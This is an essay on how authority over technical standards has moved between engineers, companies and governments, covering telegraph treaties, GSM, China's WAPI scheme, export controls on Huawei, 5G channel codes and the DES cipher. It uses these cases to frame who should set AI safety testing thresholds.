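# How authority over technical standards moves between experts and governments, from the telegraph to AI safety

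## What gives a technical standard its authority

A technical standard is a published specification or procedure that many parties agree to follow. It may set the size of an object, the format of a message or the steps of a test, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards bodies, which draft and approve standards, range from a United Nations agency to loose associations of engineers with no formal members. For more than 150 years, the authority to write standards has moved back and forth between engineers, companies and governments, first for the telegraph and telephone, later for encryption and the internet, and now for artificial intelligence testing.

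International standards, for example, fix the dimensions of shipping containers. As Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, that is why containers stack neatly and cranes all over the world can load them onto ships quickly. No law obliges manufacturers to use those dimensions, but a container of another size would be hard to sell.

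Scholars disagree about what counts as a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) reserve the term for documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 specialists for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use that definition because a looser one would include too many kinds of document. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli prefer a looser definition, which also covers the rules that expert bodies set in practice without official standing. The looser definition is more useful for a history of authority because some very important specifications, including the internet's protocols, came from outside the officially recognised bodies.

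An AI safety standard is an agreed method or threshold for testing, safeguarding, monitoring or reporting on AI systems that could cause serious harm. Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, and the model fails all ten attempts in testing. This is weak evidence, because a model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time. In general, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt will fail all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 attempts without a success. To rule out a rate of 0.1 percent or more, they need about 3,000.

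The result of a test depends on its conditions as well as the number of attempts. Three hundred failures against one network reveal little about a different network. The result also depends on which tools the model had, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and whether they switched off the safeguards that ordinary users meet. A standard would set the number of attempts and these conditions in advance, so that "the model lacks this ability" meant the same thing from every developer.

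Statistics can supply the figure 299 only after somebody has chosen the 1 percent success rate and the 95 percent confidence level, and statistics can't settle those choices. A 1 percent success rate might be tolerable in a model that only a few vetted customers can use and intolerable in one that attackers can run a million times. Setting the rate means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and statisticians have no special authority to decide that. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, makes the same point about bias in algorithms, arguing that how much of it a society should accept is an ethical question beyond the technical competence of standards bodies. Much of the argument over who should write AI safety standards arises because a single document mixes technical and political decisions.

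### How standards bodies decide

Most standards bodies first seek consensus. ISO/IEC (2026) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) define it identically in their current rules, as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The bodies differ in what they do when somebody still objects.

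The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, relies on rough consensus among individuals. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a design, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it will always draw complaints. The working group then examines each reason and either changes the design or explains to the objector why the flaw is unimportant or not worth fixing. If the chair judges that the group has truly answered the objection, the work goes ahead even if the objector still disagrees, though the objector may appeal.

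On Resnick's account, rough consensus does not depend on how many people are on each side. A hundred supporters against five objectors may fall short of it if nobody has answered the five, and five supporters against a hundred objectors may reach it. The IETF also could not easily hold a vote, because it has participants but no members, and so no list of voters. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum to get a sense of the room, but the hum is supposed to start the discussion. Resnick strongly criticizes what he calls "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, leaving both flaws in the standard. He also concedes that the IETF often fell short of this ideal, and that many of its decisions had become hard to distinguish from majority votes.

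Other bodies count votes by company. ETSI, a private association under French law, gives its members votes according to their size. A firm with up to €135 million in communications-related turnover holds 4 votes, and a firm with more than €8 billion holds 29. The government department of one of Europe's largest economies also holds 29. A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. Formal European Standards instead need a weighted vote by country.

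The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) brings together seven regional and national standards bodies from Asia, Europe and the United States to write the specifications for mobile networks. It uses the same 71 percent threshold, but under the working procedures of 3GPP (2025), each voting member has one vote instead of a weighted one. A corporate group can still have several votes, because it may register several of its companies as members, and up to 16 of them may vote in one ballot. Members gain the right to vote by attending meetings and lose it if they stay away. In both bodies, members are supposed to seek consensus first, and the company vote is a fallback.

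A third group gives each country one vote. In ISO and IEC, national standards bodies appoint the experts who draft a text, but the experts act in a personal capacity. The national bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Votes against the draft are not counted unless they come with technical reasons, a rule that resembles the IETF's insistence on reasons. Some national bodies are state agencies, but others, such as the American National Standards Institute, are private organisations, so a country's vote is not always cast by its government.

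In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, governments hold the votes. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Companies may draft and comment, but their objections count for less at the final stage. ITU (2023) set out the approval procedure in a working text, and ITU (2024) left it unchanged in the next edition. A draft first goes to all members for a four-week review. If serious comments come in and the experts cannot resolve them, the responsible group tries to reach unopposed agreement at a meeting. Failing that, the text passes unless two or more states present oppose it. Any state in the room can also declare that the text has policy or regulatory implications, and it must then go through a separate procedure.

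These methods differ most in whether what they count can be traded. A country can offer its vote on one standard in return for support on another, or for something unrelated to standards. An unanswered engineering objection can't be usefully traded this way, because the flaw remains whatever the objector receives for keeping quiet. This is a strong reason to prefer the IETF's method for questions that have technical answers. The method helps far less with choosing between a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent risk, because an objector may value safety more than the rest of the group does, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

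### Expertise, adoption and law

A standard's authority comes partly from expertise. People defer to a standard because they believe its writers know the subject and tested their claims, not merely because a committee followed its procedure. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that established technical procedures give standards bodies a strong reputation with governments and industry. Lawmakers rely on that reputation when they lack the expertise to judge a subject themselves. Hennessy and Mügge add two less flattering motives: standards are easier to amend than statutes, and it is convenient to settle sensitive questions away from public scrutiny.

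A second source of authority is adoption. Once most ships, cranes and lorries take one size of container, that standard has force no matter who wrote it. But Sheehan and Feldgoise report that firms usually ignore an approved standard if industry finds it useless, and that this has happened to many standards from the ITU, where participants complain that geopolitics drives decisions. Many companies have stopped attending or following the ITU's standards work, and its 194 member governments have not been able to make up for that loss.

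Adoption works best where each user gains by matching the others. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railway track, where no train can use a line that joins two gauges. AI models seldom need to fit together like this, and a safety test mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it. Companies therefore usually adopt safety standards under pressure from regulators or customers, or to protect their reputations. The interviewees described low uptake of international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, was one of the exceptions. In some industries a dominant buyer can require its suppliers to be certified, but AI models serve so many sectors that few buyers have that leverage.

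Law is the third source, and it can work without the other two. A legislature can require people to follow a standard that no expert admires and no company would choose. People will still comply, at least on paper, as long as inspectors check and courts impose penalties.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Legislators can give a standard authority most directly by naming it in a statute or regulation, which turns a voluntary document into a legal duty. They can also leave the standard voluntary but reward its use. In the European Union, if a company's product meets a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, the product is legally presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports. The company may prove compliance some other way, though this is usually more expensive and less certain.

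Governments also give standards authority through their purchases. If a ministry buys only AI systems tested by a given method, other systems remain legal, and firms that don't want government contracts can ignore the requirement. But firms that do want them may find it cheaper to build one version for everybody, in which case private customers also get systems tested by that method.

Trade law also presses governments to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members that need a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory rule about a product, must base it on relevant international standards where these exist or are about to be complete. They may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective such as national security, preventing deception, or protecting health,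 safety or the environment. The article's examples of good reasons are climate, geography and fundamental technological problems. A similar duty applies to the procedures governments use to check that products comply.

When a government decides to regulate, the article makes an otherwise optional standard the expected starting point for national law. A government that follows the standard is much safer from a trade complaint than one that writes its own. The article does not oblige any country to regulate, and it places no duty on companies. Roberts and Ziosi think the exceptions are broad enough that national rules diverge anyway. The agreement deals with goods, and lawyers have not settled how far it applies to an AI model that customers use as an online service.

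Even a rule with loopholes gives states a reason to control what counts as international. The agreement describes an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, which fits ISO, IEC and the ITU far better than a group of AI developers. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China could exploit this by pushing a domestic standard through the ITU, where safeguards are weak, and then requiring every company in its own market to meet the "international" standard, which would disadvantage foreign firms. The standard would gain legal force from the ITU's approval even if experts had little respect for it and few companies wanted to use it.

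### Who holds the authority

Standard-setting authority therefore consists of several powers, which different people may hold. It depends on who may take part, who sets the agenda, who settles disputes, and who can make the result binding. The first three differ quite a lot from one standards body to the next.

| Body | Who may take part | Who sets the agenda | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
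| IETF | Any individual | Working groups, under charters that the IETF's steering group approves | The chair, subject to appeal |
| ETSI | Paying members, including companies, governments and universities | Four or more members can propose a European Standard; the European Commission can request one | The Board and the General Assembly |
| 3GPP | Members of the seven partner bodies | Technical groups propose work; a coordination group adopts it | The technical groups by vote, then the coordination group on appeal |
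| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national bodies or partner organisations appoint | National bodies and committees, among others, propose; a two-thirds vote accepts | Committee leaders judge consensus; national bodies vote |
| ITU | States, companies and other organisations | Study groups, within mandates from a conference of the membership | States, two of which can stop a text |

None of the standards bodies can fine a company or close a market, so only legislators, regulators and buyers can make a standard binding.

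Engineers who complain that they are losing authority over a standard may be referring to any one of these powers. A government that cites a finished standard in a statute takes over only the last, and the engineers may welcome it. A government that decides which problems the committee will work on takes over the agenda but not the drafting. A rule that only official delegates may attend changes who takes part, which can alter the outcome before anyone objects. A single reform can give experts' work more legal force while leaving them less say over its subject.

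In delegation, officials ask experts to write the standard and keep a veto over the result. In displacement, governments decide the content themselves. Hennessy and Mügge draw on a related distinction in the study of global governance. Some expert bodies hold authority that a government granted and can withdraw. Others already had authority when the government enlisted their help, and it can influence them only with inducements such as money, staff, endorsement or public criticism. Hennessy and Mügge argue that in practice the relationships lie along a continuum. If officials use their veto often enough, or threaten it early enough, they begin to dictate the text.

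Whether a government has delegated to experts or displaced them depends on whether technical objections can still change the draft. Suppose a government asks statisticians and security researchers to write the network break-in test, then refuses to put it into law until they lower the tolerated success rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The government has delegated, because it made the judgement about risk and left the experts to work out that the test now needs about 3,000 attempts. If two governments instead settle on 50 attempts because one of them wanted a concession on chip exports, they have displaced the experts. A statistician could point out that 50 failed attempts cannot rule out a 5 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, but nobody would be obliged to answer.

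## Telephone standards, 1865 to 5G

Governments held authority over telecommunications standards from the beginning. In the 1850s European states made separate agreements with their neighbours so that telegrams could cross borders, and in 1865 the French government brought 20 states together in Paris to replace these with one treaty. The delegates signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May. It made Morse code the common alphabet for international telegrams, protected the secrecy of correspondence and gave everybody the right to use the international telegraph. The states founded the International Telegraph Union, which later became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), to run the system.

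Telephone engineers got their own committee in 1924, and telegraph engineers got one soon afterwards. In 1956 the ITU merged the two into the International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee, known by its French initials, CCITT. The committee published its standards as voluntary Recommendations.

Engineers drafted the Recommendations, but most worked for national telephone administrations. Dupuis (2007), who led the French delegation on mobile phones, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* that as late as 1982 these administrations were generally government-owned monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their country's equipment makers. A CCITT delegate's administration might therefore judge a design, buy it and approve it for sale. Because the same officials represented both experts and governments, the two had little reason to fight over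 authority.

The CCITT's assembly met only every four years to approve finished standards, and until the mid-1990s an average standard took about four years to complete. This pace was bearable while telephone networks changed slowly, but by the 1980s computer makers were selling products before any committee had written a standard for them.

### GSM

National fixed-line networks only had to connect at the border, but a mobile phone has to work with the local network wherever its owner takes it. In the early 1980s the Nordic countries shared one analogue mobile system, Britain adapted an American one, and France, Germany and Italy developed their own. Phones stayed expensive because each market was small. Western Europe had more than 300 million people but only 7.4 million analogue mobile phone users at the end of 1993, according to *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*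 (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013).

In June 1982 the Dutch administration warned CEPT, the association of Western European post and telephone administrations, that a newly opened radio band at 900 megahertz would soon fill up with more incompatible systems. CEPT set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile or GSM, to design a common system. Its first chairman had reason for doubt because CEPT's members rarely reached unanimity and often adhered poorly to the standards they did agree on, as he recalls in *The Road To GSM* (Haug, 2007).

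In the winter of 1986–87 a French research centre tested rival radio designs in Paris. Most of the committee had worked on a narrowband design, which splits the band into many narrow channels, each shared by eight calls that take turns in rapid time slots. Alcatel, a French equipment maker, promoted a ready-made wideband design with fewer, broader channels. It performed well, but much of it was proprietary. When the committee met in Madeira in February 1987, 13 delegations favoured narrowband, and only France and Germany wanted wideband. Haug recalls that even in those two countries, working-level engineers preferred narrowband while their superiors preferred wideband. In Ericsson's history of the meeting, he describes politics as "an area where we engineers had no power".

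To get round the deadlock, Stephen Temple, the British delegate, proposed that the committee adopt narrowband as a "working assumption" and keep refining it, without naming a winner. According to Ericsson, this let the French and German delegates go home without having conceded. Over the next two months the French and German administrations met several times with Alcatel and with each other, and accepted the majority view. On 19 May 1987 the governments of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Bonn that confirmed narrowband.

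At France's request, the Bonn declaration also insisted on slow frequency hopping, in which a phone changes channel repeatedly during a call. If one channel is weak where a caller is standing, the phone soon switches to a better one, and interference spreads more evenly over all the calls. Most delegations in Madeira had feared the complexity, so they made hopping optional for networks but compulsory in phones. The French wanted ministers to sign the requirement so that nobody could reopen the question. Dupuis believes that without hopping, a newer technology would soon have replaced GSM. This judgement is somewhat partial, because the French administration had paid for the development work.

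Politicians therefore made the final decision on narrowband. They could have decided otherwise, but they chose what the great majority of the engineers had recommended. In the terms used for the network break-in test, the governments delegated, because technical arguments could still change their minds. Haug and Dupuis both told this story at an anniversary seminar twenty years later, so their account may flatter the engineers a little.

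Governments contributed most by guaranteeing that the finished design would have frequencies and customers. In June 1987 the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), which required member states to reserve two blocks of the 900 megahertz band exclusively for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991 and to plan for giving it the rest of the band as demand grew. The directive also required a common specification, digital speech transmission, and access for users from other member states, but it left nearly all of the engineering open.

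According to GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987, promising to open GSM networks in 1991. This commitment let manufacturers invest in a system that had no users. Within about a year, the committee had written some 3,000 pages of specifications and operators had signed ten contracts for equipment. The promise was easier to make because most of the signatories were still state monopolies, with no domestic competitor that might choose another system. Commercial service began in 1992, a year late, and by 2007 more than 700 operators around the world used GSM.

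Political support was limited, though. Dupuis remembers that experts at the European Commission favoured a single standard in principle but doubted that the committee would ever agree on one and questioned whether digital radio was feasible. He advises people who write standards "not to expect too much from politicians."

### Industry takes over

The GSM committee began as a closed group of telephone administrations. From 1987 manufacturers could contribute, but only as part of an operator's delegation. That year the European Commission, which wanted a single market by 1992 and did not want national telephone authorities and their suppliers writing separate standards, asked for ideas. According to the Archives of IT, this led to the founding of ETSI in 1988. The GSM committee moved to ETSI in 1989, and manufacturers gained the right to take part directly. Here a public authority encouraged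 the transfer of standard-setting away from governments because it expected companies to remove trade barriers that the governments had kept up.

Around the same time, governments were splitting their telephone administrations into regulators and commercial operators, and letting rivals into the market. Beijer (2007) recalls that openness and mutual trust between operators ended once they had to compete. The monopolists on the early GSM committee had been able to share research results freely because none of them could take another's customers.

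Work on the third generation of mobile phones then spread beyond Europe, with specialists from Japan, the United States and China joining before ETSI and its counterparts abroad set up 3GPP in 1998. A standards body needs official recognition in its own country or region to become a partner in 3GPP, and the partners decide by consensus (Rosenbrock 2007). Governments therefore have some influence over which bodies may join, but no special vote in the technical meetings.

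The ITU also reorganised, turning the CCITT into its Telecommunication Standardization Sector, ITU-T, in 1993. In 2001 it introduced a faster procedure that cut the average approval time to about two months. By then the companies that built mobile networks were writing the detailed specifications for them elsewhere. The ITU kept its authority over the radio spectrum, where only agreement between states can stop one country's transmitters from interfering with another's, and it formally endorses each generation of mobile technology.

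### China's Wi-Fi standard

China was the first large country to try to take authority back. Wi-Fi's original encryption was weak, and the IEEE, a US-based association of engineers that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was working on a replacement called 802.11i. In December 2003 the Chinese government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security scheme, instead. Foreign firms could get the technology only by partnering with one of about two dozen Chinese companies that the government had chosen (Cromer 2005, *China's WAPI Policy*). The government cited security, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was safer than the alternative.

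China's WAPI rule was to apply from 1 June 2004. In February, American companies asked the Bush administration to take a harder line, and in April China suspended the deadline indefinitely after a day of trade talks in Washington (Mark, 2004, *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*). The suspension resulted from bargaining between the two governments, with little involvement from cryptographers, and came alongside Chinese promises on intellectual property enforcement and third-generation phones.

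China then asked the joint committee of ISO and IEC to recognise WAPI as an international standard, which would have made a later mandate much easier to defend under trade law. By early 2005 the Chinese side was complaining of unfair treatment. China Daily (2005) reported that the committee had refused to discuss WAPI and 802.11i together and had asked delegates to vote on the IEEE's proposal, and that Chinese officials blamed "international monopoly forces".

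In the March 2006 ballot, 22 percent of the voting members supported WAPI and 86 percent supported 802.11i, according to documents that InformationWeek described. Many voters worried about the lack of openness in WAPI's security protocols. This was a serious technical objection, because outside cryptographers can't look for flaws in an encryption scheme if its designers keep parts of it secret.

China asked ISO to annul the result and accused the IEEE of conspiracy, insults and intimidation. China's official news agency gave no details of the charges, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006). ISO called a meeting in the Czech Republic to hear the appeal, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

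The Chinese government failed twice, for different reasons. At home, its market was large enough to make a mandate a credible threat, and only another government could persuade it to withdraw it. In ISO and IEC, it needed other countries' votes and had little to persuade them with except the merits of a scheme they could not fully inspect.

### The Huawei listing

Thirteen years later the US government weakened American engineers' position in the standards bodies, apparently without meaning to. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, on its Entity List, which required American firms to get a licence to export anything to it. US export law covers technical information as well as goods, so an engineer who explained a design at a meeting with Huawei staff present might be breaking the law.

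The department foresaw part of the problem and, six days after the listing, issued a temporary licence that permitted American participation in 5G standards work where Huawei was present. Companies were still afraid, and by June Intel, Qualcomm and others had told their staff not to discuss technical matters with Huawei's engineers, according to Softpedia's *US tech firms forbid employees to get in touch with Huawei* (2019). Industry and government officials told Reuters that American engineers stayed silent in the meetings while Huawei gained a stronger voice, in a report the South China Morning Post carried as *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*.

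Fixing the problem took three rules over five years. In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share low-sensitivity technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if the purpose was to develop a standard in a recognised standards organisation. A lawyer who had represented more than 150 standards organisations told Reuters, in an article published by TechCentral, that some foreign consortia would not meet the rule's definition of one. The rule also did not cover the many other Chinese companies on the list that attended the same meetings.

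A second rule, in September 2022, covered other listed companies and dropped the restrictive definition of a standards organisation. But it applied only to companies listed under the main provision of the export rules, and the department had added more than 400 under other provisions since June 2020. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. In July 2024 the department exempted standards work from the export rules, whoever takes part, provided that the technology is of low sensitivity or concerns encryption and that the standard's writers have published it or intend to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) concluded that the danger of giving up American leadership in standards far outweighed the risk of sharing such material.

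The bureau also reported that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. Its account rests on testimony, largely from companies that wanted looser rules, rather than a count of missing proposals, so it cannot show how far any particular standard changed. But the department was describing the effects of its own policy, so the admission went against its interest. Although the US government never tried to dictate what 3GPP wrote, its export controls changed who felt free to speak there, which benefited companies that did not have to worry about American law.

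### Channel codes for 5G

Three years before the listing, 3GPP had made a technical choice that many people now describe as a contest between China and the United States. Radio links corrupt some of the bits they carry, so networks add redundant bits according to a mathematical rule, called a channel code, that lets the receiver find and correct the errors. The older generations relied mainly on turbo codes. For 5G, 3GPP's engineers compared turbo codes with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960, and polar codes, which the Turkish information theorist Erdal Arıkan published in 2009.

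An LDPC decoder can run many simple checks at once, which suits large blocks of data at high speed. Polar codes work well for very short messages, such as the control signals that tell a phone when to transmit. The companies also had money at stake. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, was a leading supporter of LDPC, and Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes. In late 2016 the engineers chose LDPC for data channels and polar codes for control channels.

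The division makes good engineering sense, but a bargain that gave each camp something would probably look the same, so the outcome alone can't show whether engineering or bargaining decided it. The case for a political bargain would be much stronger if the engineers had picked polar codes for large data blocks, where LDPC decoders were faster and easier to build.

People outside 3GPP soon saw the choice in terms of national rivalry. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of betraying its country because it had supported LDPC over polar codes, which Huawei preferred, in one of the 2016 meetings. Lenovo's founder felt obliged to defend the company in public. In Gorman, Kamath and colleagues' *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026), a collection from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, the consultant Shotaro Nagino describes the adoption of polar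 codes as China using standardisation as a weapon. Nagino writes that Huawei holds close to two-thirds of the patents on polar codes, so it could collect licence fees from Qualcomm and Ericsson while selling its own equipment cheaply.

Nagino leaves out that 5G uses polar codes only for control channels and LDPC for data. Nagino also suggests that Western governments in effect rejected the standard that contained polar codes when they excluded Huawei's equipment. But Ericsson and Nokia, which supplied much of the replacement equipment, build to the same 3GPP specifications. If a country removes every Huawei antenna from its network, its phones will still use polar codes and Huawei will still own the patents.

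### State direction or company strength

Figures on national influence are better for the general standards bodies than for those that write telephone standards.

| Measure | Year | China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees with Chinese participation | 2005 | 465 | | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| ISO committees with Chinese participation | 2021 | 668 | Third, behind the UK and Germany | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
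| ISO committees with Chinese participation | 2024 | 763 | First | Gorman and colleagues |
| ISO committee secretariats | 2021 | 69 | Sixth; Germany, the US, the UK, France and Japan held more | Sheehan and Feldgoise |

Nagino also writes that China gained 233 ISO secretariats between 2013 and 2023, while the United States lost 139. If China held only 69 committee secretariats in 2021, the figure of 233 must include other posts, probably the leadership of smaller working groups. Counts of "leadership posts" vary enormously with what the analyst includes, so any single figure can mislead.

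The most widely cited measure of influence over telecommunications standards is patents. Perez and Chen report, in *US tech firms to remain involved with Huawei on 5G standards*, that Chinese companies held an estimated 35 percent of the patents that firms had declared essential to 5G by 2020, against about 13 percent for American companies. Huawei alone held about 15 percent. Companies make these declarations themselves and have reasons to declare too many, so the shares reflect ambition as well as influence. 3GPP files technical proposals under company names, so national shares of proposals depend on how analysts classify multinational firms. Nationality is easier to identify in the ITU's top posts, which are elected. Houlin Zhao of China was secretary-general from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, who won 139 of 172 votes against a Russian candidate, has held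 the post since. Over the same years, the standards sector had a South Korean director and then a Japanese one.

Nagino attributes the growth in Chinese participation to a state-led campaign, and cites a report that the Chinese government covers about $300,000 in participation costs for its technical experts in 3GPP. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, compared countries' roles in ISO and IEC with measures of their innovation. It found that China's rise mostly reflects its economic growth and research output, and that European countries hold more positions than their innovation would predict. It saw no clear sign yet that any country had captured these bodies, but warned that this could happen. Its data do not cover 3GPP or the ITU, where the strategic stakes are higher.

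Testimony from participants mostly supports the less alarming view. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mainly industry associations, made to a US government inquiry in 2021. Only one described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned it as a concern, though some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of losing business in China. However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had received orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. The Chinese government also subsidises companies for each proposal they submit, which has flooded the ITU with weak ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that accounts of bloc voting tended to come from bodies where governments are the members, such as the ITU.

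The voting rules help to explain this. Because 3GPP requires 71 percent of votes to pass a text, a disciplined national bloc with 30 percent could block one but could not pass one without many foreign companies. Lenovo's vote against Huawei in 2016 is hard to reconcile with tight state direction. But after the public outcry two years later, another Chinese company might hesitate to do the same, even if no official gave an order.

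State direction and company strength are also harder to separate than the debate suggests. Huawei's engineers win arguments in 3GPP partly because they arrive with well-prepared drafts, and participants who write the early drafts often shape the final text. If public money pays for some of that preparation, the influence belongs to both the company and the state. The quality of the standard depends more on whether other engineers can reject a bad draft, as they can in 3GPP. The ITU offers weaker protection against bad drafts, which is one reason Huawei took its "New IP" plan to redesign the internet's protocols there, and one reason China's diplomats now take an interest in the ITU's work on AI.

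### 6G and the threat to refuse

Work on 6G follows the established division of labour between the ITU and 3GPP. In 2023 the ITU agreed a framework that sets out what the technology should achieve, and in 2025 3GPP's engineers began technical studies, with the first specifications due around the end of the decade. Governments have entered the discussion much earlier than they did for 5G. In February 2024 ten of them, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and France, published shared principles for 6G that covered both engineering goals and national security.

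By 2026 some advisers wanted governments to go further. Nagino proposes that Japan, the United States and Europe prepare to refuse any standard that damages their economic security while 3GPP is still writing it, and use their combined markets to establish a different one. Governments would not need extra votes in 3GPP, because engineers would know that some designs could lose them a third or more of the world market, and would probably avoid those designs whatever their technical merits. A country that refused the common standard would also give up the single large market and the phones that worked abroad, which made GSM cheap and useful. China made a similar threat over Wi-Fi in December 2003, when its own market was much smaller, and withdrew it less than five months later.

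## Encryption standards and the intelligence agencies, 1973 to 2026

Concerns about secrecy counted against China's Wi-Fi scheme in 2006. American engineers had raised the same concerns about their own government thirty years earlier, when it chose its first public encryption standard.

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s governments did nearly all the serious work on ciphers, and most American experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency protects American government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. A strong public standard helps with the first job and hinders the second, because foreigners can use it too. People who wanted a secure standard therefore had reason to doubt the NSA's advice, even though its experts were the best qualified to give it.

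### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (1973), later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for encryption algorithms "suitable for commercial and nondefense government use". Few people replied, and the bureau asked again in August 1974. IBM, which had developed a cipher to protect cash machines, sent in the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

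The bureau relied on the NSA to evaluate the candidates. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, some staff in the bureau's new computer security programme had also come from the NSA. Officials inside the NSA disagreed about whether to help. Some thought that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading other people's. Others saw that a single influential algorithm might drive out its competitors, which would leave the agency fewer ciphers to worry about.

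The NSA's clearest influence was on key length. IBM had planned for 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 64-bit key would take 256 times as long.

At a workshop in August 1976, engineers argued about how soon somebody could build a machine to try every DES key. Most estimated that it would cost $10 million to $12 million, take 2 to 10 years to build, and need 6 months to 10 years to run through the keys, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). One scientist thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. The committee concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the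 scientists it consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years.

Critics also suspected that the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, hid a trapdoor. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without these tables, the cipher would reduce to equations that are easy to solve. The bureau published the tables but not the reasons for the numbers in them. IBM explained that the NSA had asked it to keep secret some of what it had learned in testing.

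The explanation came out in the 1990s. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir described an attack that compares pairs of messages. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The same key bits are added to both, so they cancel out when the attacker looks only at the difference. If an S-box often turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can predict a trail of differences through the rounds and work back to the key. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but it was impractical against all sixteen rounds.

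Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that the company had known about this attack since 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers required that for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. Each S-box involved in the attack therefore produces the predicted difference at most one time in four. The wiring between rounds ensures that the attack involves at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about nineteen over twelve rounds, so the whole prediction holds at most about once in 270 billion tries. In practice, the best version of the attack needed more than a million billion bytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

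IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing its reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes, so he was hardly neutral, but the tables were public and readers could count the pairs themselves. Still, the secrecy had left users unable to tell a hidden strength from a hidden weakness for about seventeen years. The tables were also not optimal against every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different one, linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages.

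The complaint about the key proved correct. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every possible key in about nine days. It found the key in a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of them, and the foundation published the design so that others could build one. Six months later the government proposed a revised standard in NIST's *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (1999). The draft favoured running DES three times over and allowed single DES only in old systems.

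The DES key length was partly a political choice, like the tolerated success rate in an AI test. It depended on how rich an attacker the standard should keep out, and the NSA had a stake in that decision. IBM's engineers kept control of most of the design, so the government left the S-boxes to them and bargained over the key length.

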